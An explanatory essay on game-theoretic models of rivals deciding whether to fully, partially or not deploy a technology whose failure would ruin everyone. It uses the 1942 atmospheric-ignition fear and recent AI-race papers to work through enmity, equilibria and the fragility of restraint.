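# Full, partial or no deployment of a risky technology when everyone would suffer the catastrophe

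## The choice and the ideas needed to analyse it

Rivals sometimes compete over a technology that could fail badly enough to ruin them all, no matter whose version failed. Some physicists feared in 1942 that the atomic bomb was such a technology, and some researchers now fear the same of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Each rival has three options. Full deployment means using the most capable version the rival can currently build. Partial deployment means using a less capable version, which the rival understands better and which is therefore less likely to cause the catastrophe. Non-deployment means using no version for now; in most formal treatments, the rival waits until the technology is safe. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) uses these options in its model of a race between two states. The model draws on game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose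 results depend on what others decide.

### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, a group of physicists met in Berkeley to study how nuclear bombs might work. One of them, Edward Teller, noticed that an explosion would heat the air far beyond any temperature yet reached on Earth. Nitrogen nuclei in that air might fuse and release energy, which would heat more air, and so on until the whole atmosphere had burned. J. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton recalled in a memoir that he first thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run any chance of ending mankind.

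The project went on anyway. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, repeats the usual explanation that Compton would have stopped if the calculated chance of disaster had been above about three in a million, and that the figure came out slightly lower. The Americans exploded the first bomb in July 1945, in the Trinity test in New Mexico.

The evidence for the cut-off itself is thin. Philip Ball's *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, in Nautilus, traces it to a 1959 article that the novelist Pearl Buck wrote for a Sunday newspaper supplement after talking to Compton. Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," Bethe wrote. In a 1991 conversation transcribed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the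 End of Earth*, Bethe recalled working through the problem in 1942 and finding the reaction incredibly unlikely. Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. By Bethe's account, Compton never saw the calculations and went on worrying.

Bethe was right that the air would not ignite, but in 1945 nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, conclude that the physicists could not yet rule out ignition on experimental grounds. The physicists did have a theoretical argument, which Teller and two colleagues wrote up in 1946, that hot air radiates energy away faster than fusion can supply it. Bethe (1946) judged existing bombs safe "by enormous margins", but insisted on a fresh calculation before any test of an improved design.

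Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, gives reasons to doubt such calculations. Wartime secrecy kept outside reviewers away, and the people checking the danger wanted their country to have the bomb. He compares the Castle Bravo test of 1954, where Los Alamos scientists expected a yield of 5 megatons and got about three times as much because they had wrongly treated one isotope of lithium as inert. Polborn dismisses a bound as exact as three in a million as fantasy. He argues that the air either burns or does not within any one simulation, so the uncertainty is about whether the physicists have chosen the right simulation. He suggests that a realistic subjective estimate might have been nearer 1 percent. That number is also a guess, but his point about models applies to any technology that nobody has yet tried.

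The episode has the features of the general problem. Two governments were at war, and each had reason to think that a working bomb would give its owner a decisive advantage. Igniting the atmosphere would have killed Germans and Americans alike. As Ord notes, a secret German programme could also have ignited it, so American restraint alone would not have removed the danger.

The Americans had all three options, at least in principle: they could test the most powerful device they could make, test a smaller one, or wait for measurements. A smaller device would have been safer in this respect, since Wiescher and Langanke report that the estimated safety margin shrank as yields rose from the 20 kilotons of Trinity to 200 kilotons and beyond. Waiting would have brought knowledge, but slowly. A purpose-built accelerator at Oak Ridge supplied the missing measurements only in the 1950s, and they showed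 that fusion was less likely than Teller and his colleagues had assumed.

### What partial deployment can mean

The phrase "partial deployment" covers several kinds of caution, and some of them do little for anybody except the actor who adopts them.

The simplest form of partial deployment is to deploy a weaker version of the technology. In the nuclear example, Polborn has the actor choose the yield of the bomb. Stafford and colleagues tie the danger to the gap between what an actor knows and what it deploys, so an actor that deploys something less capable than it could runs a smaller risk. A weaker version lowers the risk to everyone as long as the danger grows with capability. A weak device that its makers barely understand would not count as partial deployment in this sense.

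An actor can also keep the strong version of a technology and restrict what it does. For AI, Polborn measures restraint by how much the system may do independently. Stafford and colleagues collect older examples from nuclear forces. Permissive action links prevent a warhead from detonating until the operator enters a secret code. President Eisenhower, in contrast, loosened restrictions by letting American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion without asking him. He wanted a fast response and knew that delegating this authority raised the chance of a war nobody had ordered. Restrictions on use protect both sides while they are in place, but the full capability remains, and a frightened government can lift them quickly.

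Deploying a technology more slowly lowers the shared risk only if somebody learns something in the extra time, either because small steps give warning signs or because research catches up. Otherwise, if an unknown threshold separates safe from catastrophic levels of the technology, as in Polborn's model, an actor who passes it slowly ends up in the same place as one who passes it quickly. Geist and Lohn, whom Stafford and colleagues quote, give some reason to expect such learning. They think military uses of AI will be most dangerous just after a new capability appears, while errors and misunderstandings are still common.

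Releasing a technology to a few chosen users reduces misuse and the number of occasions on which something can go wrong. It offers no protection if a single use is enough to cause the catastrophe. The Trinity nuclear test, for example, involved one user and one use. The technology can also spread beyond the chosen users, as when criminals stole and used cyberweapons that the United States government had developed for itself.

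Even if a cautious version of the technology is safer, deploying it may not reduce the overall danger, because rivals also choose what to deploy. In Polborn's model, the chance of catastrophe depends only on the boldest actor, so caution by anyone else affects only who wins. Partial deployment counts as the safe choice only when compared with full deployment, and it usually adds risk compared with waiting. Polborn's model and that of Stafford and colleagues both treat partial deployment as releasing a weaker or more restricted version, and neither varies the number of users.

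### Expected payoff, best response and equilibrium

To compare the options, an analyst gives each outcome a number, multiplies it by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. The sum is the expected payoff. Polborn sets surviving but losing at 0, catastrophe at −1 and winning at π, a measure of how much the actor wants the prize. The expected payoff is then

−(chance of catastrophe) + π × (chance of surviving and winning).

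Suppose that deployment raises an actor's chance of winning from 30 to 60 percent and brings a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. Let π be the value of winning as a fraction of the loss from catastrophe. The actor gains 0.3π and loses 0.01 in expectation, so it should deploy if π exceeds one thirtieth. If the risk is three in a million, the threshold falls to one hundred-thousandth. When π lies between these two thresholds, the decision depends on which estimate of the risk the actor believes. Compton's first reaction corresponds to π = 0, which means that no prize justifies any added risk.

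Stafford and colleagues use a different scale for the same three outcomes. Winning is worth 0, catastrophe −1, and losing −e, where e, which they call enmity, lies between 0 and 1. An actor facing certain defeat would gamble on victory or catastrophe as long as the chance of catastrophe was below e. The two scales are related by e = π/(1 + π), so a π of 1 is an enmity of one half. An actor with that enmity would accept a chance of catastrophe just under one half to avoid certain defeat. Polborn thinks almost everybody would refuse such a gamble.

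An actor's best response is the option with the highest expected payoff, given what the rival does. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each actor, in which everyone is playing a best response. Nobody in an equilibrium gains by changing strategy alone, but the outcome can still be bad for everyone.

A small example shows how much the choice to deploy depends on the payoffs. It leaves out partial deployment for now, so two rivals each either deploy or hold back. Each deployment independently has a 30 percent chance of causing the catastrophe. If both hold back, the technology eventually becomes safe and each has an even chance of winning. If only one deploys and no catastrophe follows, it wins. If both deploy and no catastrophe follows, each again has an even chance of winning. Each cell below gives one actor's expected payoff at enmities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, in that order.

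| | Rival holds back | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Actor holds back | −0.40 / −0.25 / −0.10 | −0.86 / −0.65 / −0.44 |
| Actor deploys | −0.30 / −0.30 / −0.30 | −0.71 / −0.63 / −0.56 |

The −0.86, for instance, is a 0.3 chance of −1 plus a 0.7 chance of −0.8.

At an enmity of 0.8, deploying gives the actor a better payoff in either column. The rival reasons the same way, so both deploy and each gets −0.71 instead of the −0.40 they would have got from mutual restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if both had chosen differently.

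With enmity at 0.5, holding back is the best response to a rival who holds back, and deploying is narrowly the best response to one who deploys. Both "everyone holds back" and "everyone deploys" are therefore equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each actor expects the other to do. This is a stag hunt, a type of coordination game named after hunters who can bring down a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Mutual restraint is far better here, at −0.25 against −0.63, but an actor who doubts the other's restraint will still deploy.

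When enmity falls to 0.2, holding back is best whatever the rival does, so an actor needs neither trust nor a treaty to choose it.

If each attempt carries a risk δ, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when e is above 2δ. When e is below 2δ/(1 + δ), holding back is best whatever others do, and between these two values the game is a coordination game. At a risk of 30 percent, the boundaries are 0.60 and about 0.46. Analysts of AI disagree about which of these games the present race resembles. This may be because, as in the example, modest changes in how much the actors mind losing, or in how risky they think deployment is, move them from one game to another.

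The assumption that the two attempts fail independently also matters. With the fear that a bomb would ignite the nitrogen in the air, either both sides' bombs would have done so or neither would. A second deployment then adds no danger to the first. At an enmity of 0.2, the payoff when both deploy rises from −0.56 to −0.37, which is better than the −0.44 from holding back alone, so the easy case becomes a coordination game. In Polborn's model, too, maximum recklessness by everyone is always an equilibrium, because an actor who holds back alone gives up its chance of winning and makes nobody safer.

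In such a game, mistakenly believing that a rival is developing the technology can do as much harm as facing a real rival. The United States approved its all-out effort to build an atomic bomb in June 1942. That same month, according to the historian James Hershberg in Voices of the Manhattan Project's *James Hershberg's Interview*, Hitler decided not to try to build one, which left the Americans "chasing a ghost". Hitler had heard that a chain reaction might continue without limit, and Polborn counts this fear among Hitler's reasons. Nautilus attributes the decision to German scientists' doubts that they could finish in time to affect the war.

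### Shared and private catastrophe

A catastrophe is shared if it harms every actor, whoever caused it, and private if it harms only the actor that caused it, as when a rocket explodes on its owner's launch pad.

A cautious actor wants its rival's technology to fail if failure would ruin only the rival, but wants it to be safe if failure would ruin both. In the high-enmity case, when the rival deploys and the actor holds back, raising the rival's chance of failure from 30 to 40 percent improves the actor's payoff from −0.56 to −0.48 if failure ruins the rival alone and the actor then wins the race. If failure ruins both, the same increase worsens the actor's payoff from −0.86 to −0.88. At an enmity of 0.2, this increase in shared risk lowers the payoff by 0.08, four times as much. When the risk is shared, each side therefore has a selfish reason to want the other's technology to be safe,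 but that reason weakens as enmity grows. It would vanish if losing were as bad as catastrophe, which is why Stafford and colleagues confine their analysis to enmity below 1.

Alongside this common interest there is an externality, a harm that one actor's choice imposes on others. In the high-enmity table, a lone deployer raises its own payoff by 0.10 and lowers its rival's by 0.46. Without any risk of catastrophe, deployment would only move 0.40 from the rival to the deployer. The risk therefore lowers their combined payoff by 0.36, and the deployer has no reason to count the rival's share of that loss. Neutral countries would also suffer the catastrophe, though they stand to win nothing.

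The externality from a shared catastrophe only loosely resembles pollution, the familiar example. A polluter among many bears a small fraction of the damage, whereas an actor who causes a shared catastrophe bears its own ruin in full, however many others are ruined too. As Polborn puts it, "dead is dead". Restraint is therefore a public good, meaning that it benefits everyone whether or not they contribute, but it also puts whoever exercises it at a disadvantage.

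The externality can do damage even without rivalry. Ord describes the unilateralist's curse, which arises when any one of several parties can take a risky step alone. The parties will estimate the danger differently, and the most optimistic one decides for all. In March 1939 Leo Szilard, Teller and Enrico Fermi met in New York to discuss whether to publish papers on the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction. Fermi wanted to publish, the other two did not, and Fermi gave way to the majority. Szilard also asked Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in France to keep quiet, but the team published in *Nature* that spring and made the possibility public.

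## A model with full, partial and no deployment

In the example above, two rivals choose once whether to deploy or hold back. In a November 2022 working paper marked as preliminary, Stafford and colleagues add partial deployment and let the race run over many periods, in which each side may come to understand the technology better. An actor that holds back now may be able to deploy more safely later, if its rival has not won or caused a catastrophe in the meantime.

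### The rules of the race

Two states compete to be the first to deploy a technology successfully. Success brings a decisive military or political advantage and ends the race. Deployment here means designing a version of the technology, producing it and trying to gain an advantage with it, for instance by threatening a rival with a swarm of autonomous drones or attacking its banks with a new cyberweapon.

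Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and both states can see both levels at the start of every period. At the end of the period, a state below level 3 moves up one level with probability α, regardless of what either state did in that period. Knowledge never falls, and a state that is behind can catch up or overtake only by luck.

After seeing the levels, the two states simultaneously choose a capability level from 0 up to their own knowledge. Choosing 0 is non-deployment, choosing a capability equal to one's knowledge is full deployment, and choosing one level less is partial deployment. A state at level 2 has all three options. A state at level 1 has only two, because one level less is 0, which is non-deployment. Deploying at capability 1 is therefore full deployment for a laggard but partial deployment for a leader. Stafford and colleagues imagine the leader's version as a more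 sophisticated design that performs as well as the laggard's and is safer.

Although the states choose at the same moment, their attempts take effect in order. The state with the higher capability gets what the working paper calls the "first shot", and a coin toss settles ties. The other state's attempt takes place only if nothing comes of the first. Bolder deployment therefore raises a state's chance of winning before its rival tries, and a win also removes the danger of the rival's attempt. A state may deploy early partly to stop a reckless rival from doing so. This motive disappears in a variant where a failure harms only the state that deployed. Without the ordering rule, a win would still prevent the rival's attempts in later periods, and Stafford and colleagues expect their main results to hold.

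A period can end with a victory or with a disaster that harms both states, and either one ends the race. Otherwise the status quo continues into the next period, either because nobody deployed or because every attempt failed. A new weapon might have a design flaw, meet a good defence, or fail to intimidate a rival whose resolve the attacker had underestimated. Failing in this way carries no penalty in the model, and the state can try again immediately.

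### The chances of victory and disaster

Under full deployment, capability equals knowledge, and an attempt causes the disaster with probability δ0. Under partial deployment, capability is one level below knowledge, and an attempt causes the disaster with a smaller probability, δ1.

The chance that an attempt neither wins nor causes a disaster is σ. It depends on capability alone: σ1 for a version of capability 1 and σ2 for a version of capability 2, with σ2 smaller than σ1 because more capable versions are less likely to fall flat. Whatever probability is left over is the chance of winning. For a state with knowledge K (below 3) that deploys at capability C, and gets its shot, this is

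1 − σ(C) − δ(K − C).

In one of their charts, Stafford and colleagues set δ1 at 0.01, δ0 at 0.11, σ2 at 0.75 and the learning chance α at 0.01, and let enmity and σ1 vary. This section's running example uses those fixed values and sets σ1 at 0.87. An attempt then has the following chances once its turn comes.

| Knowledge and choice | Wins | Causes disaster | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2, partial deployment (capability 1) | 12% | 1% | 87% |
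| Level 2, full deployment (capability 2) | 14% | 11% | 75% |
| Level 1, full deployment (capability 1) | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| Level 3, any deployment | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Two restrictions preserve the trade-off between performance and safety. First, σ1 + δ0 must be below 1, so that a state at level 1 has some chance of winning. Here the sum is 0.98, which leaves that state a 2 percent chance. Second, σ1 − σ2 must exceed δ0 − δ1, so that a state at level 2 wins more often with full deployment than with partial deployment. Here the differences are 0.12 and 0.10, and the state wins 14 percent of the time with full deployment and 12 percent with partial deployment. With the other values fixed, the restrictions require σ1 to be between 0.85 and 0.89.

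With these numbers, full deployment looks unattractive because it adds two percentage points to the chance of victory and ten to the chance of disaster. It looks somewhat better for a side that gets the first shot or strongly dislikes losing.

In the two rows for capability 1, raising knowledge from level 1 to level 2 cuts the chance of disaster by ten percentage points and raises the chance of victory by the same amount, while the chance of a harmless flop stays at 87 percent. Because σ depends only on capability, every disaster that better understanding prevents becomes a victory. One could equally assume that a state with a better understanding of its weapon would avoid some disasters by having the weapon shut itself down, and would win no more often than before. That would make both knowledge and waiting for it less valuable.

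### Payoffs and the safe level

The payoffs use the scale introduced earlier: 0 for winning, −e for losing and −1 for a disaster. The model adds a fourth outcome, a race that never ends, in which each state gets −q. Here 0 < q < e, so an endless stalemate is worse than winning and better than losing.

These payoffs do not shrink with time, so a victory after a hundred periods is worth as much as one today, and the technology brings in no income along the way. The only disadvantage of waiting is therefore that the rival may act first, which makes the model rather favourable to restraint. A government facing an election, or a company burning through its investors' money, would be less patient.

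The model assumes that a state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can neither cause a disaster nor fail. Stafford and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption gives states at lower levels a stronger incentive to wait. They also examine a variant in which full deployment at level 3 is as dangerous as at the lower levels, though more likely to succeed, and report largely similar results.

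A state that reaches level 3 always deploys. If only one state is at level 3, it can deploy at capability 3, which its rival cannot match. It then gets the first shot, wins for certain and receives 0, the best possible payoff. If both states are at level 3, both deploy fully and a coin toss decides the winner, so each has an expected payoff of −e/2. A state that held back would lose for certain and receive −e. When q is less than half of e, both states would prefer to leave the technology unused for ever, but each could then win outright by deploying, so the stalemate cannot last. In equilibrium, no race goes on for ever and neither state receives −q.

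The disaster risk therefore comes entirely from what the states do before either reaches level 3. If both held back until then, the risk would be zero, and two states that started at the same level would each have an expected payoff of −e/2.

### Strategies and equilibrium

In the races under study, before either state reaches level 3, a state can be in one of three positions: leading at level 2 against a rival at level 1, lagging at level 1 against a rival at level 2, or tied with its rival at level 2. Stafford and colleagues write a strategy as (a, b, c), the capabilities the state chooses when leading, lagging and tied, respectively. A leading or tied state can choose 0, 1 or 2, and a lagging state can choose 0 or 1, so there are 18 possible strategies.

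A state that follows (0, 0, 0) waits for level 3 whatever happens. With (2, 1, 2), it deploys fully in every position. With (1, 0, 1), it deploys partially when leading or tied and holds back when lagging. A 1 means full deployment in the middle place but partial deployment in the other two.

The working paper looks for symmetric pure-strategy Markov-perfect equilibria. "Symmetric" means that both states follow the same three numbers, though they may act differently at any moment because one leads and the other lags. "Pure-strategy" means that neither state randomises. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium I. Observable Actions*, define a Markov strategy as one that depends only on past events that still affect payoffs. Here only the two knowledge levels matter, so with the same knowledge levels a state acts the same way towards a rival that has held back for fifty periods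 as towards one that deployed in every period and failed. "Perfect" means that the strategy must be a best response from every possible position in the race, including those that may never be reached, which rules out empty threats.

Maskin and Tirole defend the restriction partly on practical grounds, since it often eliminates many of the equilibria that a game played over time would otherwise have. They also regard it as the simplest behaviour consistent with rationality, and as a way to take seriously the idea that "bygones are bygones". They quote an objection from the economist Ariel Rubinstein. Suppose a bargainer's strategy is always to demand half of a surplus, but the bargainer demands 60 percent seventeen times in a row. The other side must still expect a demand for half in the next round, which is an odd belief. Maskin and Tirole answer that Rubinstein is describing people who are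 unsure of each other's preferences, and that a different version of the concept, in which people update their beliefs, fits that case.

The restriction is a drawback in a study of restraint, because governments do watch what their rivals have done and respond to it. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a companion paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, point out that actors in a Markov-perfect equilibrium cannot sustain cooperation by threatening to punish a breach. They consider the approach useful for studying incentives but unable to capture self-enforcing agreements, which they think were essential in past competitions. Stafford and colleagues chose it to study what happens when somebody changes the material facts of a race, such as how risky an attempt is or how bad it is to lose. The restraint they find among states does not come from fear of retaliation.

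Even with these restrictions, the same parameters can produce several equilibria. The working paper then reports the one with the lowest overall disaster risk, given where the race starts. Its results are therefore best cases, and real rivals may fail to coordinate on them. Stafford and colleagues find in their computations that the best and worst equilibria differ most when the temptation to trade safety for performance is moderate. When the temptation is moderate, states refrain from the riskier choices only if they expect their rival to do the same, as in the stag hunt described earlier.

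### One period of a tie

Suppose that states A and B from the running example are both at level 2 and both deploy partially. A coin toss decides that A goes first. A wins with probability 12 percent and causes a disaster with probability 1 percent. In the remaining 87 percent of cases, B gets its turn, with the same chances. B therefore wins with probability 0.87 × 0.12, or 10.4 percent, and causes a disaster with probability 0.87 × 0.01, or 0.87 percent. The probability that neither state wins or causes a disaster is 0.87 × 0.87, or 75.7 percent.

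Before the coin toss, each state has an 11.2 percent chance of winning in this period, and the chance of a disaster is 1.87 percent. If the race continues, each state has a 1 percent chance of reaching level 3 before the next period. Probably neither will, and they will face the same choice again.

The repetition is what separates per-attempt risk from overall disaster risk. Let x be the chance that a race in this position ends in disaster, if both states go on deploying partially for as long as they are tied at level 2. Either the disaster happens now, or the race survives the period with nobody reaching level 3 and the chance is x once more:

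x = 0.0187 + (0.7569 × 0.99 × 0.99) × x.

The solution is about 0.072, so a 1 percent risk per attempt becomes a 7 percent risk over the whole race. In 87 percent of races, one state wins by partial deployment. In the remaining 6 percent, someone reaches level 3 first and the race ends safely.

Few races end with mastery, because learning is slow. The tie lasts just under four periods on average, but if both states waited, it would take about fifty periods for the first of them to reach level 3. If the chance of learning were 25 percent, the value Stafford and colleagues use in two other charts, the same behaviour would carry an overall disaster risk of about 3 percent.

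Whether the states would behave like this depends on enmity. At an enmity of 0.5, a state that deploys partially against a partially deploying rival expects a payoff of −0.304. If it held back for one period and then returned to partial deployment, it would expect −0.334, because the rival would have an unopposed attempt. If it deployed fully for one period, it would be sure of the first attempt, and its chance of winning in that period would rise from 11.2 to 14 percent. But the chance of a disaster in that period would rise from 1.9 to 11.75 percent, and its expected payoff would fall to −0.360. Since either change would leave the state worse off, partial deployment by both is an equilibrium in the tie. Both states would do better, at −0.25, if both waited for level 3, but at this enmity each would be tempted to deploy while the other waited.

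### What the model leaves out

The model of Stafford and colleagues treats the speed of research as fixed. In reality governments and companies decide how hard to push, and some later models make this the central choice. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) lets laboratories choose their research effort. In an illustrative calibration, three competing laboratories pass through the most dangerous stage of AI development in 18 months, while a common limit on their research would extend it to 69 months. Such competition leaves less time to learn how to deploy safely, an effect that Stafford and colleagues' model cannot represent.

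Stafford and colleagues say that if effort is costly, a state that could no longer afford to keep up might deploy a dangerous version just to end the race. They expect this to be rare, since they can hardly name a historical case in which research alone imposed unsustainable costs. Producing weapons and maintaining armies have more often strained societies. They also leave out races that end because the laggard gives up. In those races, they would expect the most corner-cutting around when one side is about to pull decisively ahead.

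The two states also cannot bargain by paying each other, sharing what they know or signing a treaty, so each can influence its rival only by deploying or holding back. Stafford and Trager's own model allows bargaining: a leader can share some of its discoveries with a laggard that agrees to stop its research. If either side breaks the agreement, both go back to racing, so their strategies must depend on past conduct. In one of their examples, the agreement holds only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. The laggard prefers to race if the lead is one, and the leader no longer thinks the trade is worthwhile if the lead is three or more.

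Everyone in the model also knows everything except the outcomes of chance events. Each state sees its rival's knowledge level, though real programmes are often secret. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) compare races in which capabilities are unknown, privately known or public. They find that when capabilities are public, states that discover a wide gap compete less, but states that discover they are close cut safety drastically to win. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety improves at its own pace. They find that restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them.

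The states know the values of δ0 and δ1, and each attempt is an independent draw from those odds, so they learn nothing about the sixth attempt from surviving the first five. This assumption is reasonable for accidents that may happen on any attempt, such as a false alarm or a stolen cyberweapon, but not for a danger like the ignition of the atmosphere, which was either possible or not. If the 1 percent in the running example were the chance that every version of capability 1 is fatal, the first attempt would show whether they were fatal, and the overall disaster risk of partial deployment would be 1 percent instead of 7.

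Finally, the model includes payoffs only for the two racing states. Disaster always counts as −1, so making it worse for them amounts to lowering e, because losing the race becomes a smaller fraction of what they stand to lose in a disaster. In the model, the two states would run the same risks whether a disaster killed a billion bystanders or none, as long as their own losses were the same.

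## When nobody deploying is an equilibrium

At an enmity of 0.5, mutual waiting is not an equilibrium for the tied states in the running example, because each would gain by deploying while the other waited. The level of enmity at which this gain appears depends on how often each version of the technology works and how often it causes the disaster.

### The condition for a tie

If both states in a tie wait for level 3, each expects a payoff of −e/2.

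Now let one of them make a single partial attempt and then go back to waiting. With probability δ1 it causes the disaster and gets −1. With probability σ1 nothing comes of the attempt, and the state is back in the race it was in before, which is worth −e/2. Otherwise it wins and gets 0. Its expected payoff is

−δ1 − σ1 × e/2.

Waiting is at least as good as this if

e(1 − σ1) ≤ 2δ1.

The same steps for a full attempt give a second condition:

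e(1 − σ2) ≤ 2δ0.

Mutual waiting is an equilibrium in the tie if both conditions hold. If a single attempt is not worthwhile, a longer series cannot be either, because the same comparison applies to each attempt.

The conditions are easier to understand in terms of decisive attempts, which end the race in either victory or disaster. An attempt is decisive with probability 1 − σ. Restraint is an equilibrium if the share of decisive attempts that end in disaster is at least half the enmity. Harmless failures don't affect this condition because they leave the state where it was. A decisive attempt replaces an even chance of losing, which lowers the payoff by e/2 on average, with some chance of disaster, which lowers it by 1.

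In the running example, 13 percent of partial attempts are decisive and 1 percent cause the disaster. The ratio of disastrous to decisive attempts is therefore 1 in 13, or 7.7 percent, and waiting remains an equilibrium against partial deployment up to an enmity of about 0.154. For full deployment the ratio is 11 in 25, or 44 percent, and the limit is 0.88. Between these limits, the states would hold back if full deployment were the only alternative, but the safer option of partial deployment gives them a reason to deploy.

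Full deployment can be more tempting than partial deployment if partial deployment is hardly safer and much less likely to work. In two of their charts, Stafford and colleagues set σ1 at 0.5, σ2 at 0.05 and δ1 at 0.05. With these values, the temptation to deploy partially ends restraint once enmity exceeds 0.2, but the temptation to deploy fully ends it at a lower enmity if δ0 is below about 9.5 percent.

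The condition for partial deployment also appears as the third case of Proposition 2 in the working paper. When e(1 − σ1) is at most 2δ1, the lowest overall disaster risk in any equilibrium is zero, whether the race starts in a tie or with a leader and a laggard. Stafford and colleagues prove this for a low δ1, an intermediate δ0 and a rate of learning that is low enough or high enough. In the running example, the result also holds when one state leads. If everyone waits, the leader wins about three quarters of the time, so it has less reason to gamble than a state in a tie. The laggard has more reason, but its attempts are more than five times as likely to cause the disaster as to win.

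### What makes restraint fragile

Waiting is harder to sustain when the weak (capability-1) version works better. In the running example, as σ1 varies over the range the model's restrictions allow, the limit on enmity falls from about 0.18, when that version rarely succeeds, to about 0.13, when it succeeds more often.

Making the weak version safer has the same effect. Suppose enmity is 0.1, so mutual waiting is an equilibrium, and research then halves δ1 to 0.5 percent. The limit drops to 0.077, and mutual waiting is no longer an equilibrium. In the best remaining equilibrium, both deploy partially, and the overall disaster risk rises from zero to about 3.6 percent.

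A technology can be so dangerous that even bitter enemies won't deploy it. Stafford and colleagues note that when both δ0 and δ1 are high enough, nobody deploys before level 3 at any level of enmity. In a tie, the condition requires them to be high enough that every version is at least as likely to cause the disaster as to win. Full deployment in the running example comes close to this, with an 11 percent chance of disaster and a 14 percent chance of victory.

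The number of racers also matters. Two evenly matched powers may hold back because each can hope to be first to a safe and effective technology. Stafford and colleagues suspect that this hope weakens as competitors join, and the arithmetic supports them. When n tied states all wait, each loses with probability (n − 1)/n, which is one half for two states and rises with n. The limit in the running example therefore falls from 0.154 with two states to 0.115 with three, and approaches 0.077 with very many.

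Because the option of partial deployment does so much to undermine restraint, models that leave it out may be too optimistic. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), two states can either pause or race towards superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people in nearly every economically relevant domain. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The harm from that catastrophe is C, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. Under the paper's formula, a mutual pause is stable once C exceeds about 1.6, provided that the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and uncertainty about the technology is at the lower of the two levels the paper charts. This corresponds to a value below 0.39 on the enmity scale.

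They suggest adding a third strategy, continuing development with more attention to safety, which they expect to be rational only in a narrow range of circumstances. Their formula suggests that this option would also make pausing harder to sustain. If a state could race more slowly at a 5 percent risk, a mutual pause would be stable only for C above about 2.9, or an enmity below 0.25. States with enmities between 0.25 and 0.39 would keep to a pause if the only alternative were racing recklessly, but would break it to race carefully.

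### Waiting is seldom the only equilibrium

Even when the condition holds, the states may not end up waiting. The table shows one state's expected payoff at an enmity of 0.1 if each state sticks to one choice for as long as the tie lasts. The figures are calculated from the model's payoffs and the running example's values, and are not results from the working paper.

| | Rival waits | Rival deploys partially |
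|---|---|---|
| State waits | −0.050 | −0.155 |
| State deploys partially | −0.074 | −0.119 |

Waiting is the best response to waiting, and partial deployment is the best response to partial deployment. The −0.119 comes from the 7.2 percent overall disaster risk calculated earlier for two states that keep deploying partially. In the other 92.8 percent of races, each state has an even chance of losing, which costs 0.05 on average:

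−0.072 − 0.928 × 0.05 = −0.119.

A state that departs from mutual partial deployment for a single period also does worse, getting −0.124 if it holds back and −0.203 if it deploys fully. So this is also an equilibrium, although each state's expected loss is more than twice what it would be if both waited.

When enmity is this low, a state deploys mainly to stop its rival's attempts, because holding back removes only the risk from its own attempts.

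In the running example, mutual waiting is the only symmetric equilibrium in the tie when enmity is below about 0.011. Between 0.011 and 0.154, the tie is a coordination game in which mutual waiting and mutual partial deployment are both equilibria. Above 0.154, mutual partial deployment is still an equilibrium but mutual waiting is not. States can therefore count on each other's restraint without trust only if they barely mind losing.

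Based on the values in the table, a state that has to choose once, for the whole length of the tie, should wait only if it thinks its rival is at least 61 percent likely to wait. The state loses more by waiting when its rival deploys (0.036) than by deploying when its rival waits (0.024).

Stafford and colleagues report only the lowest-risk equilibrium, so they count a race with these values as risk-free. The same race carries a 7 percent risk if the states expect the worst of each other, and the model includes no account of how they would come to expect anything better.

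Other models also allow restraint without guaranteeing it. In the region that Roussel and colleagues call "Trust", mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. In the evenly matched case above, their formulas place this region between enmities of about 0.10 and 0.39. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, where firms can respond to each other over time, racing and restraint are both equilibria when the disaster risk, the speed of safety progress and the firms' profits are intermediate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that racing is the only rational choice once a race is under way, but it takes the rival's acceleration as given, which amounts to considering only the right-hand column of the table.

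One experiment suggests that people respond to what a rival does. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference. The parallel with a shared catastrophe is loose, because the setback hit only the participant who had taken the risk.

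### Delay and renunciation

In the central model, nobody deploys only in the period before any state reaches mastery (level 3), because a state that reaches it always deploys. Waiting removes the risk of disaster, but a state that waits can still be defeated, and enmity appears in the condition only because of that possibility.

The condition for this equilibrium does not depend on the learning rate α. If both states wait, each has an even chance of winning whether mastery takes five periods or five hundred, and a failed attempt returns them to that same even chance. The learning rate therefore affects the value of waiting and the value of attempting in the same way, and cancels out.

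This depends on waiting being free. Suppose a state loses a little in each period without a winner, such as the expense of staying on alert. The wait in the running example lasts about fifty periods, so at an enmity of 0.1, a loss of about 0.0005 per period, or one two-thousandth of the loss from the catastrophe, would end the states' restraint. If they learned faster, they could bear a larger loss per period.

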